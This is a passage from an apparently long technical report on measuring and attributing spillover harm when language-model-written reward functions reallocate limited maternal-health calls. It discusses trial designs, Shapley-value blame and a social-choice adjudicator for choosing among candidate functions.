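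Advertisers' limited budgets also link otherwise unrelated auctions. Basse and colleagues simulated a change to the method that decides which auctions an advertiser with a limited budget can enter. When both arms drew on the same budget, the estimated effect was about zero, whatever the true effect was. When each advertiser had a separate budget for each arm, the error nearly disappeared. The conditions for removing the error completely are unlikely to hold in practice, but separate budgets worked well in the simulations even without them.

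Liu, Mao and Kang (2020), in *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design*, used separate budgets in two real marketplaces at LinkedIn. Interference in such markets can bias an estimate by up to 230% of the effect itself. But a company can't divide its budgets indefinitely, and *Interference Among First-Price Pacing Equilibria* (2024) notes that this severely limits how many such experiments it can run.

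In ARMMAN's first field trial, each of the two arms that received calls had its own weekly quota. A trial of a prioritization request could also give each arm its own quota, with one arm using the default list and the other using the requested list. Women would compete for calls within each arm, as they would in the full programme, so the trial would include the losses that this competition causes.

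### One trial, one sample

In an ordinary drug trial, each patient's treatment is independent of who else enrolled, so 10,000 patients provide 10,000 separate observations. But when the number of calls is fixed, adding one woman with a high Whittle index pushes somebody else off the list. Mate and colleagues therefore say that such a trial gives only one independent sample of each policy's performance, however many people take part.

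This is less of a problem in large trials. Boehmer and colleagues prove that, as the arms grow, the estimates follow a normal distribution closely enough to give valid confidence intervals. In their main simulations with 5,000 people per arm, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value between 93.5% and 95.6% of the time.

The larger problem is noise from people who would not get a call under either policy. Suppose Uma is in the default arm, Veena is in the arm with the request, and neither gets a call. If Uma engages in three of ten weeks and Veena in seven, the four-week difference appears in the raw totals as an effect of the request, even though the request affected neither of them.

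Mate and colleagues remove this noise by swapping people between arms in the analysis. Suppose neither woman received a call, and neither would have received one in the other arm. If the random draw had swapped them, every call in the trial would still have gone to the same person. The researchers therefore know how that imaginary trial would have turned out, with the four extra weeks now in the default arm. Averaging the real and imaginary trials gives each arm five weeks from this pair, which removes the false difference.

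Two people can swap only if both conditions hold:

1. They received calls in exactly the same weeks, or no calls at all.
2. Each would have received the same calls in the other arm. The software checks this by comparing her score under the other policy with that arm's cut-off in every week.

The person exactly at the cut-off must stay where she is, because moving her would change the cut-off for everyone else. Averaging all the women without calls, though easier, would bias the result, because the two policies leave out different kinds of women and that difference is part of what the trial is meant to measure.

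Mate and colleagues prove that their method introduces no bias and never increases the variance. In simulations, it cut the error by up to about 70%, and one reshuffled trial was as precise as the average of 2 to 13 ordinary trials. The method helped most when calls were scarce. When the two policies were identical, one reshuffled trial was as precise as the average of 13 ordinary trials if the budget covered 3% of people, and of 5 if it covered 25%.

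### Finding the people who lost their calls

Reshuffling could seemingly also be used to estimate how much highly educated women lost, though Mate and colleagues report totals only for whole arms. The same swaps are valid if the researchers count only those women's engaged weeks. But a woman whom one policy would call and the other wouldn't can never be swapped, and she is the person a spillover affects. Reshuffling would therefore reduce the noise from other women without making her own loss any clearer. It also gives a single estimate with no confidence interval.

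Boehmer and colleagues' method focuses on the people whose treatment differs. It compares the women selected for calls under a policy with the women in the no-call arm who would have been selected. In simulations based on ARMMAN data, this made confidence intervals about a third as wide as those from the usual comparison of whole arms, which sometimes needed arms ten times as large to be equally precise.

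They also used it to re-analyse ARMMAN's later trial of 9,000 women. In each arm with calls, 60% of the women received one over six weeks, and their average benefit was hard to distinguish from zero. But the women called in the earlier weeks under the newer approach clearly benefited. If the women at the top of a list generally gain most, a mild request that displaces only those near the cut-off may do much less harm than a strong one.

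A trial of a request could adapt this method. In both arms, the software would compute the call lists under both policies and mark the women whom only the default policy would call. Only those in the default arm would get these calls, so the difference in outcomes between the two groups of marked women would directly estimate the loss. Nobody would have to guess in advance which demographic group might suffer. The comparison is cleanest in the first week. After that, the calls change who is engaging, which makes it harder to tell whom the other policy would have called.

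### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, with a significance threshold of 0.05. Suppose a request lowers the share of highly educated women who engage from 50% to 48%. The number needed in each arm is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.48 × 0.52) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 9,800

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The trial needs about 10,000 highly educated women per arm, in addition to everyone else. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a fall of one point would require about 39,000 per arm.

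An average fall of two points could mean that one woman in 15 lost a call that would have raised her chance of engaging by 30 points. If the trial can identify those women, it needs far fewer people. About 30 displaced women per arm are enough to detect a fall from 40% to 10%, and a subgroup of 450 would contain that many.

Without such a method, researchers have to test one subgroup after another, and each test is another opportunity for a false alarm. The usual correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For the same two-point fall, the numbers become:

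| Subgroups tested | Chance of a false alarm without the correction | People needed per arm in each subgroup with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9,800 |
| 5 | 23% | 14,600 |
| 20 | 64% | 18,700 |
| 100 | 99% | 23,300 |

The false-alarm figures assume that the tests are independent and that no subgroup has lost anything. The required number grows fairly slowly with the number of tests, but every subgroup has to reach it. If the smallest of 20 subgroups made up 10% of the women, the trial would need about 373,000 women in total. ARMMAN's system served a little over 350,000 mothers in its lifetime.

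Losses spread across many people are even harder to detect. In the earlier example of 10,000 women who all became slightly less likely to get a call, each woman's chance of engaging fell by 0.3 percentage points, so about 30 fewer women engaged each week. If about half of the women normally engage, a trial would need around 436,000 women per arm to detect this drop. If the policy chooses whom to call by lottery, there is also no list of displaced women to focus on.

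Enrolling more women doesn't necessarily help, because the number of calls is fixed. *Operational Dosage* (2024), which studies trials of services with limited capacity, found that recruiting more people does not increase their power. Suppose a request takes 100 calls, each worth 30 points, from a subgroup of 1,500 women. The subgroup's average falls by two points. In a subgroup of 6,000, the same loss lowers the average by only half a point. Being equally likely to detect that smaller drop would require a trial 16 times as large, but this one is only four times as large. A larger trial therefore needs more callers as well as more women.

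### Experiments on recommender systems

On a video platform, both arms of an experiment usually share creators and a model, as they probably did in Meta's experiments. If requests from viewers in one arm make the model's recommendations 3% worse for everyone, both arms decline equally and the experiment shows no effect. This interference between the arms is the harm to be detected, though experimenters usually treat interference as a nuisance that distorts the result they care about.

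*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment with this problem. The platform changed the recommendations of 10% of its users, but its model learned from everyone's viewing, so the other users' recommendations could drift towards the new policy. The paper therefore treats its estimates as lower bounds. Keeping the treated share small limits the drift, but then the experiment can't show what would happen if everyone received the change.

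Researchers have proposed several ways to separate the arms. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) keeps the shared data but weights each item in training. An additional model predicts how likely an item is to have come from each arm, and the weights are chosen so that each arm's training data resembles what that arm would have produced alone. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) considers assigning whole clusters of users to the same arm. It uses a large field experiment to document the bias from shared data and run a preliminary test of this remedy.

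To measure losses to creators, a platform can divide both creators and viewers into arms, so that viewers see only the creators in their own arm. If a request then moves views from one creator to another, both the gain and the loss stay within the arm. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, found that this separation itself leads to worse matches between viewers and videos, because the system has fewer videos to choose from. They ran an experiment on a large platform with the same policy in every arm, so any difference had to come from the design. Viewers who could see new content from only 10% of creators spent 12.3% less time on it than viewers who could see 70% of creators, and finished 19.0% fewer of the videos.

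The effect on people's whole feeds was about a tenth as large, and when both arms are equally restricted, most of it cancels out of the comparison. But the experiment then measures the spillover on a platform with a poorer choice of videos than the real one. Shen and colleagues estimate that each arm would need 47% of all creators and viewers to keep the loss of viewing time below 5%, so only one experiment could run at a time. No two-arm experiment could keep the loss of finished videos below 5%.

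Another option is a switchback, which applies each policy to everyone in alternating periods. It keeps the full choice of videos, but the effects of one period can carry over into the next. This would be a serious problem for a model that keeps learning from what people watch.

*Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (Shekhar and Howard, 2026) presents a way to choose an experiment design before anyone knows which kind of interference will dominate. Six designs are scored on bias, precision, cost and other risks under a range of possible mechanisms, and the one with the best worst-case score is selected. In tests with partly simulated interference, the selected designs were assignment by individual user for an advertising dataset, switchbacks for fashion recommendations, and assignment by cluster for short videos. A platform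 would have to repeat the exercise with its own data, and the result would depend on which mechanisms it considered.

If a request has already changed the policy for everyone, there may be no unaffected group to compare against. *Minimax-Optimal Static Estimators Under Interference* (2026) suggests measuring outcomes under the new policy, then using assumptions about how strongly people can affect one another to bound what would have happened without it. The bounds may be too wide to show whether a small group lost anything, so keeping a comparison group from the start is much better.

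## Attributing the loss to a request, a model or a shortage

A comparison group can show that highly educated women lost 2.5 engaged weeks, but it can't show why. A supervisor typed a sentence, a language model turned it into code, a selection rule picked that code from several candidates, and a planner applied it to imperfect data when there were too few calls for everyone. Changing any one of these might have prevented the loss.

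Causal attribution identifies which changes would have prevented the loss, but it doesn't settle who deserves blame. *MACIE* (2025), which presents a method for explaining how groups of AI agents behave, argues that causal attribution is necessary for moral or legal responsibility, but that intent, context and human oversight also matter. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, note that blame, unlike causal responsibility, depends on what a person believed at the time. A supervisor who had good reason to think her request was harmless may have caused a loss without being to blame for it.

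### Changing one thing at a time

The usual starting point is the but-for test, which asks whether the loss would have happened without a particular cause. Suppose a supervisor asks for priority for low-income mothers and the model triples their rewards. In the ten-call example, this moves five calls away from highly educated people. The programme can rerun the simulation with one thing changed each time:

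| Possible cause | What to change | When the five people keep their calls |
|---|---|---|
| The words | Rephrase the request, but use the same model and selection rule | The new wording produces a weight below 2.5 |
| The model's reading | Have the model write new functions from the same sentence | The new functions have weights below 2.5 |
| The selection rule | Choose from the same candidates by another rule | It picks a candidate with a weight of 2 |
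| The planner | Give another planner the same function and data | It ranks the five above the people who displaced them |
| The data | Correct the estimated call effects | The next low-income people gain 0.15 weeks from a call, not 0.2 |
| The budget | Add calls | The programme can make 45 |

Yang and colleagues used the same kind of test when they ran a task with and without another user's earlier exchange.

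The effects of the words and the model's reading are the hardest to separate, because the words affect the call list only through the reading. Resampling the model's output helps to separate them. Suppose the model writes 20 functions from the same sentence, and four triple the rewards while 16 only double them. If each of the four causes a loss of 2.5 and the others cause none, the average loss is 4/20 × 2.5 = 0.5. If the programme used one of the four, 0.5 of its loss is what the sentence typically produces with this model, and the other 2.0 came from an unlucky draw. If all 20 functions tripled the rewards, none of the loss would be due to the draw, and the next step would be to try other wordings and other models.

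Two readings of one sentence can differ a lot. In an example that Verma and colleagues published, the request was to focus on people with high education. One candidate function rewarded only the engagement of graduates. Another subtracted points for nearly every level of schooling and left out engagement altogether, which gave the planner no reason to call anyone. Total engaged time was about 10% lower under this second function, and women who had left school by fifth grade had 9% less. The words were identical, so they can't explain the difference. (The model did choose the better function.)

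Sometimes the wording of the request is the more likely cause. For the request about women who might have technical trouble with a phone, Behari and colleagues show one function that favours women who are illiterate, use their husband's phone or prefer evening calls. Another favours only women who use their husband's phone and registered through certain organisations. On average, 6% of the entries in the model's final functions for this request were also in the researchers' own function, compared with at least 93% for four other requests. If clearer wording makes the interpretations of the request agree, the original wording was at least part of the cause.

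The selection rule can matter even when the request's wording and the candidates are reasonable. In simulations based on ARMMAN data, asking the language model to avoid shifts in characteristics the request didn't name lowered the average shift only from 0.302 to 0.276. An explicit selection rule that counted those shifts lowered it to 0.099, so much of the shift was avoidable without changing the request.

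The planner also affects who gets the call. Suppose the reward function counts Bina's engaged weeks 1.5 times as much as Asha's. A planner that uses the Whittle index would still give the call to Asha. A planner that looks only a week ahead would give it to Bina, because a call has the same immediate effect on both women.

More than one of these tests can succeed for the same loss. In the ten-call example, a weight of 2, better data or a larger budget would each have saved the five calls. The results therefore can't be added up as shares of the loss, such as 60% caused by the model and 70% by the data.

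### Two requests that are harmless alone

The same difficulty arises between users. Suppose Priya asks for priority for people with low incomes, and Meera asks for priority for people with low education. Each request doubles the rewards of the people it names, so rewards for people with both characteristics are multiplied by four. The five highly educated people on the list score 0.5, and the next people in line have a low income and a low education:

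| Requests in force | Score of the next people in line | Loss to highly educated people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0 |
| Priya's | 0.4 | 0 |
| Meera's | 0.4 | 0 |
| Both | 0.8 | 2.5 |

If Priya withdraws her request, the whole loss disappears, so the but-for test attributes all 2.5 weeks to her. It also attributes all 2.5 weeks to Meera, for a total of 5.0, twice the actual loss. Adding either request alone to the default policy causes no loss, so measuring from that starting point attributes nothing to either of them.

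Suppose a third supervisor, Nisha, repeats Priya's request and doubles the rewards again. Any two of the three requests are enough to move the calls, so withdrawing one makes no difference. Under the but-for test, nobody is then to blame, although highly educated people still lose 2.5 weeks.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, simulated four agents that earned a reward only if enough of them moved to the lower level of a graph. All four stayed on the upper level. The researchers blamed each agent for the improvement it could have made by changing only its own behaviour. The blame added up to more than the total loss when one agent moving down would have earned the reward, and to zero when two had to move.

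### The Shapley value

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result. A request's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the loss across every possible order of adding the requests. Whichever of Priya's and Meera's requests comes first adds 0, and the second adds 2.5, so each has a Shapley value of (0 + 2.5) ÷ 2 = 1.25.

In general, let n be the number of requests and v(S) the loss when only the requests in the set S are in force. The share of request i is a sum over every set S that doesn't contain i:

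share of i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of requests in S, and the first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly those requests come before i. With Nisha's request included, each of the three gets 0.83.

The case for this method rests on a theorem that Triantafyllou and colleagues restate for decisions over time. The Shapley value is the only method with three properties:

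- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total loss.
- **Symmetry:** two requests that add the same amount to every combination get equal shares.
- **Contribution monotonicity:** a request's share depends only on what it adds to each combination, and doesn't fall if those additions grow.

It follows that a request that never adds anything gets a share of zero.

These properties justify the division only after somebody has decided what to divide and among whom. Suppose Meera types two milder requests instead of one, each multiplying rewards by about 1.41. Together they still double the rewards, so the call list is the same as before. But either one combined with Priya's is enough to move the calls. Priya's share rises from 1.25 to 1.67, and Meera's two requests get only 0.83 between them. A programme that published these shares would encourage people to split their requests.

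*MACIE* warns that symmetry, which gives equal credit for equal contributions, may conflict with other ideas of fairness, such as those based on need. Priya and Meera get equal shares even if one was helping a group in desperate need and the other was doing a favour for a friend.

Performance monotonicity, as Triantafyllou and colleagues call it, also seems attractive, especially for encouraging good behaviour. It requires that, if everyone else's behaviour stays fixed, a person doesn't get more blame for a choice that leads to an equal or better result. They prove that no method of assigning blame can combine this property with efficiency, symmetry and zero blame for those who add nothing.

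The example of the two supervisors shows why. When both requests double rewards, symmetry and efficiency require shares of 1.25 each. Suppose Priya's request triples rewards instead. The list with both requests is the same, so performance monotonicity requires her share to stay at 1.25. But her request would now move the calls by itself, so Meera's would add nothing to any combination and must get a share of zero. Efficiency then gives Priya 2.5, which contradicts the 1.25. The Shapley value also gives her 2.5, which seems right in this case because her request could now do the damage without Meera's.

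Triantafyllou and colleagues propose an alternative, average participation, which satisfies a weaker version of performance monotonicity but can leave some of the loss unassigned. Like the Shapley value, it assigns Priya and Meera 1.25 weeks each. When Nisha is included, it assigns each of the three only 0.48 weeks and leaves about 1.07 of the 2.5 weeks unassigned.

They also consider cases where the facts are uncertain. Their principle, named after the jurist William Blackstone, is that nobody should get more blame just because information is missing. Suppose a call was worth between 0.3 and 0.5 weeks to each of the five displaced people. The total loss is then between 1.5 and 2.5 weeks, and a cautious programme would attribute 0.75 weeks to each supervisor rather than 1.25. In their simulations, relying on a single best estimate usually gave an agent too much blame, while the cautious method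 never did but assigned less of the loss.

### What each supervisor could have known

Suppose Priya typed her request on Monday, and the software correctly told her that nobody would lose a call. Meera typed hers on Tuesday, while Priya's was in force. If the software had compared the list with and without Meera's request, it would have warned Meera of the 2.5-week loss. Meera could then have known about the loss when she made her request, while Priya could not, even though their Shapley values are equal.

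If the software compared Meera's request only with the original default policy, it would have shown her no change. In that case, the organisation seems more blameworthy than either supervisor, because only the organisation could see both requests and it chose how to combine them. If the software used the larger of the two weights instead of multiplying them, the combined weight would stay at 2 and nobody would lose a call.

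The calculation also assumes that withdrawing one request would leave the other in place. That assumption fails if Meera made her request only because she had seen Priya's take effect. Triantafyllou and colleagues (2022) discuss a bodyguard who puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin who poisons the coffee only if he has seen the antidote go in. A widely used definition of causation counts the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, although there would have been no poison without it. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that accounts for how one person's decisions depend on another's. In a simulated card game, correcting for such problems changed the players' degrees of responsibility by as much as 50% to 112% in total, depending on the method.

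Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, measure how much of an action's effect passes through later decisions. In one simulated case, a clinician and an AI assistant fail to cure a patient with sepsis. If the clinician had overridden the assistant's choice of treatment at one point, the patient would have had an 82% chance of recovery. About 46% of this effect comes from how the clinician and the assistant would have acted afterwards, and 54% from the change in the patient's condition. The method then uses the Shapley value to divide the 46% between the clinician and the assistant.

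A call programme could use the same approach to separate the effect of Priya's request on the women's engagement from its effect on what other supervisors requested. But the sepsis figures describe what would have happened to one patient, and causal models that fit the same data can imply different outcomes for that patient.

### The Clarke externality

Instead of dividing the loss, the programme could report what each request costs other people, given all the other requests in force:

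externality of a request = everyone else's welfare without it − everyone else's welfare with it

"Everyone else" means everyone the request isn't meant to favour. For Priya's request, those are people with high incomes. When Meera's request is in force, they gain 2.5 weeks from the calls if Priya makes no request and 0 if she does, so the externality of Priya's request is 2.5 weeks. The same calculation for highly educated people gives an externality of 2.5 weeks for Meera's request.

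The economist Edward Clarke proposed in 1971 that each participant in a collective decision should pay an amount equal to the loss their participation causes the others. Economists call this the Clarke pivot payment, because only people whose participation changes the outcome have to pay. Suppose two people bid 10 and 7 for a painting. Without the higher bidder, the other would have won a painting worth 7 to him, so she pays 7. She has no reason to bid less than the painting is worth to her, since a lower bid can't reduce her price and might lose her the painting.

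The payment gives each person a reason to consider the full harm she could prevent, but it isn't meant to divide the loss among them. Priya and Meera would together pay 5.0 for a loss of 2.5, and with Nisha's request in force, none of the three would pay anything.

Unlike the definition of spillover harm, the formula lets one person's gain cancel another's loss. If a request took 2.5 weeks from one group of high-income people and gave 2.5 to another, its externality would be zero.

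Actual payments would work badly in a health programme. Priya isn't asking for a call herself, so charging her would penalise her for speaking up for poor women, and she might stop doing so even when their need was greater than the loss to others. If ARMMAN paid on her behalf, the money would come from the budget that pays for calls. Charging the women who received the calls would favour those who could pay, which is the opposite of what Priya wanted.

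Clarke's argument for honesty also assumes that people know what an outcome is worth to them and bear its gains and losses themselves. A supervisor instead has to guess what a call is worth to someone else. The externality is still useful information. Before confirming her request, a supervisor could see that five people would lose a total of 2.5 engaged weeks because of it.

### Is the shortage really to blame?

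One could object that the real cause is the shortage of callers. In the ten-call example, highly educated people gain only 2.5 weeks under the default policy, but they would gain 10.5 if there were a call for everyone. They therefore lose 8.0 weeks to the shortage before any request is made, much more than the 2.5 they lose because of the two requests.

Both the shortage and the requests pass the but-for test. The shortage means that some people have to go without calls. But it was just as severe under the default policy, when these five people had calls, so the requests explain why they are the ones who now go without.

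A larger budget might not reduce the spillover. With 45 calls, the default policy would call the ten people who gain most and have 35 calls left for 70 people who each gain 0.2 weeks. If it chose among them at random, about half of those calls would go to highly educated people. Priya's and Meera's requests would send all 35 to people with low incomes and low education. Highly educated people would be better off than they were with ten calls, but they would lose about 3.5 weeks compared with the new default, more than the original loss of 2.5 weeks. Some spillovers involve no shortage, such as the wrong patient count that Omar got because of Lena's definition.

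Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, suggest a way to separate avoidable from unavoidable harm. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If both had braked, there would still have been a 12% chance of a crash, because one car has a 20% chance of failing to stop, the other has a 60% chance, and they crash if both fail. Mu and Najib therefore attribute only 0.88 of the crash to the cars' decisions. Dividing this by Shapley value gives 0.64 to the car with the better chance of stopping and 0.24 to the other, because braking the first car would have reduced the risk more. They say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility.

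By this reasoning, we can attribute the 2.5 weeks to Priya and Meera, who could have avoided that loss with the calls available, but not the 8.0 weeks, because they can't hire callers.

If a funder could have paid for 45 calls and refused, the funder's decision belongs in the calculation too. The five people's loss then depended on three decisions, and the Shapley value assigns 0.83 to each decision. Whether the funder deserves blame depends on what else the money paid for. But if an organisation leaves its budget out of the calculation, it can make a shortage it chose look like its supervisors' fault.

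## Choosing among reward functions by a stated rule

An organisation that can't hire more callers can still change how its software chooses among reward functions. In the Decision-Language Model, the language model both writes the candidate functions and chooses one, so nobody can tell in advance how it will weigh one group against another. Verma and colleagues designed the Social Choice Language Model (proposed in 2024, revised in 2025) to separate these two tasks. A language model still writes the candidates, but an adjudicator chooses among them by a rule that the user selects.

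Social choice theory studies how to turn people's conflicting preferences into a single decision, as in an election. Here the reward functions are the candidates and the clauses of the request, such as "prioritize low-income mothers" and "prioritize older mothers", are the voters.

### From clauses to scores

The system works in three steps:

1. The Decision-Language Model's loop runs for five rounds with four reward functions in each, and all 20 candidates stay in the running.
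2. A scorer rates every candidate against every clause.
3. A social welfare function combines each candidate's scores into one number, and the highest number wins.

Verma and colleagues tried two scorers. For the simulation scorer, the Decision-Language Model first writes a separate reward function for each clause. The scorer then simulates each candidate's call list and measures the reward the list earns under each clause's function, as a percentage change from the default policy. The other scorer is quicker and uses a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each candidate's simulated results fit each clause.

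The language model therefore still has a lot of influence. If it writes a function about schooling for a clause about young mothers, the simulation scorer will rate every candidate by the wrong standard, and the adjudicator will pick the candidate that best serves the wrong group.

### Three rules and three winners

Suppose a request has two clauses, one for low-income mothers and one for older mothers. Three invented candidates, called Steep, Mild and Even, have these scores out of 10:

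| Candidate | Low income | Older | Average (utilitarian) | Geometric mean (Nash) | Minimum (egalitarian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 9 | 1 | **5.0** | 3.0 | 1 |
| Mild | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | **4.2** | 3 |
| Even | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | **4** |

The three rules each pick a different candidate here. The utilitarian rule picks the candidate with the highest average score, which is also the one with the highest sum. The Nash rule picks the candidate with the highest product of scores, which is also the one with the highest geometric mean. The egalitarian rule picks the candidate whose lowest score is highest.

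All three are generalized means. For n positive scores, the generalized mean with parameter p is:

M(p) = [ (s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n ]^(1/p)

When p is 1, the power mean of the clause scores is their ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. A lower p gives more influence to the clause with the lowest score.

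Kim and colleagues note that generalized means are the only social welfare functions that satisfy several standard conditions, such as treating all voters alike and keeping the same ranking when the units change. These conditions don't determine p, so somebody still has to choose among Steep, Mild and Even.

### A clause for people the request doesn't name

A user can add a clause such as "do not shift the distribution of education". For each candidate reward function, the software uses the earth mover's distance to measure how much the spread of engaged time across education levels differs from that under the default policy. It then rescales the distances so that the smallest scores 1 and the largest scores 0.

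Suppose Steep shifts education by 0.25, Mild by 0.15 and Even by 0.05. Multiplied by 10 to match the other clauses, their new scores are 0, 5 and 10:

| Candidate | Low income | Older | Education unchanged | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Mild | 6 | 3 | 5 | 14 |
| Even | 4 | 4 | 10 | 18 |

The utilitarian rule now picks Even instead of Steep.

Because of the rescaling, though, a candidate's score depends on which others are in the pool. Suppose the language model also writes a terrible function that scores 1 on each of the priority clauses and shifts education by 1.25. It has the largest shift, so it scores 0 on the clause about shifts, and the other three candidates' scores on that clause rise to 8.3, 9.2 and 10. Their sums become 18.3, 18.2 and 18.0, so Steep wins again, and adding a function that nobody would use has changed which women get calls.

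The clauses are also scored on different scales. Verma and colleagues score a priority clause by its percentage change, so two candidates might differ by only 0.1 or 0.2, but the scores for a shift clause always range from 0 to 1. In a simple sum, the shift clause could easily outweigh the request. A request that names one of their three characteristics also gets two shift clauses, one for each of the others. Users can correct for this by weighting each clause, but then they again face the difficulty of choosing weights.

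Another optional clause asks the system to maximize total utility, meaning everyone's engaged time.

### How much damage can noisy scores do?

The scores contain errors because they come from a limited number of simulations or from a language model's ratings. Verma and colleagues prove a bound on how much these errors can worsen the choice. Suppose every observed score is between α and 1/α times the true score, where α is between 0 and 1. Let B be the truly best candidate and C the one the adjudicator chooses.

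The proof uses two properties of a generalized mean, written M below. It is monotonic, so raising a score never lowers the mean. It is also homogeneous, so multiplying every score by the same positive number multiplies the mean by that number. Then:

1. M(true scores of C) ≥ α × M(observed scores of C), because each true score is at least α times the observed one.
2. M(observed scores of C) ≥ M(observed scores of B), because the adjudicator chose C.
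3. M(observed scores of B) ≥ α × M(true scores of B), because each observed score is at least α times the true one.
4. Therefore, M(true scores of C) ≥ α² × M(true scores of B).

The relative regret is how far C falls short of B, as a share of B's mean, so it is at most 1 − α². If every score is accurate to within a factor of 0.9, the regret is at most 19%. No smaller bound always holds. If two candidates have true scores of 1.00 and 0.81, errors of the permitted size could give both an estimated score of 0.90, and the adjudicator might pick the worse one.

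The proof requires positive scores, but the simulation scorer's scores often aren't positive. The default policy scores 0, and a candidate that harms a named group scores below 0. The assumption about errors can't hold when the true score is negative. For example, if the true score is −10% and α = 0.9, the observed score would have to be both at least −9% and at most −11%.

Negative scores can also make the Nash rule choose badly. A candidate that leaves one group 10% worse off and another 20% worse off has a product of 0.02, which is higher than the 0.01 of a candidate that leaves both groups 10% better off. The paper defines its rules only for positive scores and doesn't describe a step for making the percentage changes positive.

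A simple fix would be to use the ratio to the default as the score, so that a loss of 10% scores 0.9. For priority clauses this adds 1 to every score, so the utilitarian and egalitarian rules would select the same candidates as before. The bound would then apply, but it could still allow a result worse than the default. If the best candidate's ratio is 1.10, an α of 0.9 guarantees a ratio of only 0.89. In that case, the scores would have to be accurate to within about 5% to guarantee a result no worse than the default.

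The bound also compares C only with the other candidates in the pool. If the language model wrote 20 poor functions, choosing the best of them would count as zero regret.

### Results for requests that name two groups

Verma and colleagues tested the adjudicator on their simulated programmes, with 2,100 people, 210 calls a week for 12 weeks, and synthetic call effects. They ran each request on 15 instances, five for each of three assumptions about whom calls help most. Nobody has tested the adjudicator in the field.

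For the 12 requests that named two groups, the average results compared with the default policy were:

| Who or what chose | Source of the scores | Sum of the two groups' changes | Change for the group that did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | None | +6.2% | −5.3% |
| Utilitarian rule | Simulation | +21.5% | +2.2% |
| Nash rule | Simulation | +20.6% | +2.1% |
| Egalitarian rule | Simulation | +11.5% | +2.1% |
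| Utilitarian rule | Language model's ratings | +8.7% | −6.5% |
| Nash rule | Language model's ratings | −0.7% | −9.9% |
| Egalitarian rule | Language model's ratings | +8.2% | −1.6% |

With simulated scores, even the worse-off group did slightly better on average than under the default. But a stated rule wasn't enough by itself, because when the scores came from a language model's ratings, the utilitarian and Nash rules left the worse-off group with a larger loss than if the model had chosen a reward function itself. These two results are exceptions to Verma and colleagues' claim that the rating-based version is better than all their baselines.

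Surprisingly, the egalitarian rule roughly halved the combined gain without helping the worse-off group any more than the utilitarian rule did. This may be because the table includes only people at the most extreme level of each characteristic, such as the lowest income bracket, while the adjudicator's scores came from functions that could define the groups differently. When the researchers included the two most extreme levels, the worse-off group gained 0.3% under the egalitarian rule and lost 1.2% under the utilitarian one.

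When they counted the three most extreme levels, every method left the worse-off group below the default, by 2.0% under the egalitarian rule, 4.4% under the utilitarian rule and 7.7% when the language model chose. This is probably because the chosen functions favoured people at the very end of the scale, partly at the expense of people just above them. A supervisor who thinks of the three lowest brackets as "low income" could therefore harm some of the women she meant to help, even with an adjudicator.

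### Results on unintended shifts

For all 18 requests, including those that named only one group, Verma and colleagues also measured how far the characteristics not named in the request shifted:

| Method | Change for the named group or groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| Language model chooses, given only the request | +6.8% | 0.302 |
| Language model chooses, also told to avoid shifts | −0.3% | 0.276 |
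| Adjudicator, given only the request | +13.1% | 0.316 |
| Adjudicator, with clauses against shifts | +15.4% | 0.099 |

(The first column of results again adds the two groups' changes when a request names two.)

Telling the language model to avoid unintended shifts hardly changed them and eliminated the benefit to the named groups. The prompt included the default policy's results and explained what an unintended shift was, but the model had to compare about 19 figures for each candidate and reply with only the number of its choice. In the published example, the two candidates shown had identical results for every group, so the model had no basis for choosing between them.

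The model was Gemini Pro, and a current model might do better, especially if it could run code to calculate the distances. Gemini Pro also chose from only the latest round's candidates, while the adjudicator could choose from all 20. But the larger pool doesn't explain the smaller shift, because the adjudicator had the same pool without the extra clauses and the shift was 0.316.

The adjudicator's extra clauses cut the shift by about two-thirds. The benefit to the named groups rose from 13.1% to 15.4%, although the difference is less than twice its standard error if the two sets of runs are independent. In the fully synthetic populations, the clauses cut the shift from 1.22 to 0.24, and the benefit hardly changed.

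The extra clause may have increased the named groups' benefit because the adjudicator maximizes its own scores, which only approximate that benefit. If it were already choosing the best candidate for those groups, the clause could only have left their benefit the same or reduced it. A large unintended shift may also be a sign that a function doesn't match the request. The function that rewarded a certain level of schooling when the request was about young mothers would probably have caused an unintended shift in education, and a clause protecting education would have counted against it. Verma and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

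The pool may also have contained several candidates that helped the named groups about equally but affected other people differently, though such candidates won't always exist. In the earlier ten-call example, the only way to give more calls to low-income people without taking all of those calls from highly educated people is to call people who are both low-income and highly educated. These people gain only a fifth as much from a call as the people already on the list.

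Protecting total engagement involved a trade-off. Adding a clause to maximize total utility reduced the average fall in engaged time from 5.4% to 3.9%, but it also reduced the benefit to the named groups from 13.1% to 8.9%. When the clauses against shifts were also included, engaged time fell by about the same amount and the benefit was 11.5%.

### What the adjudicator leaves unprotected

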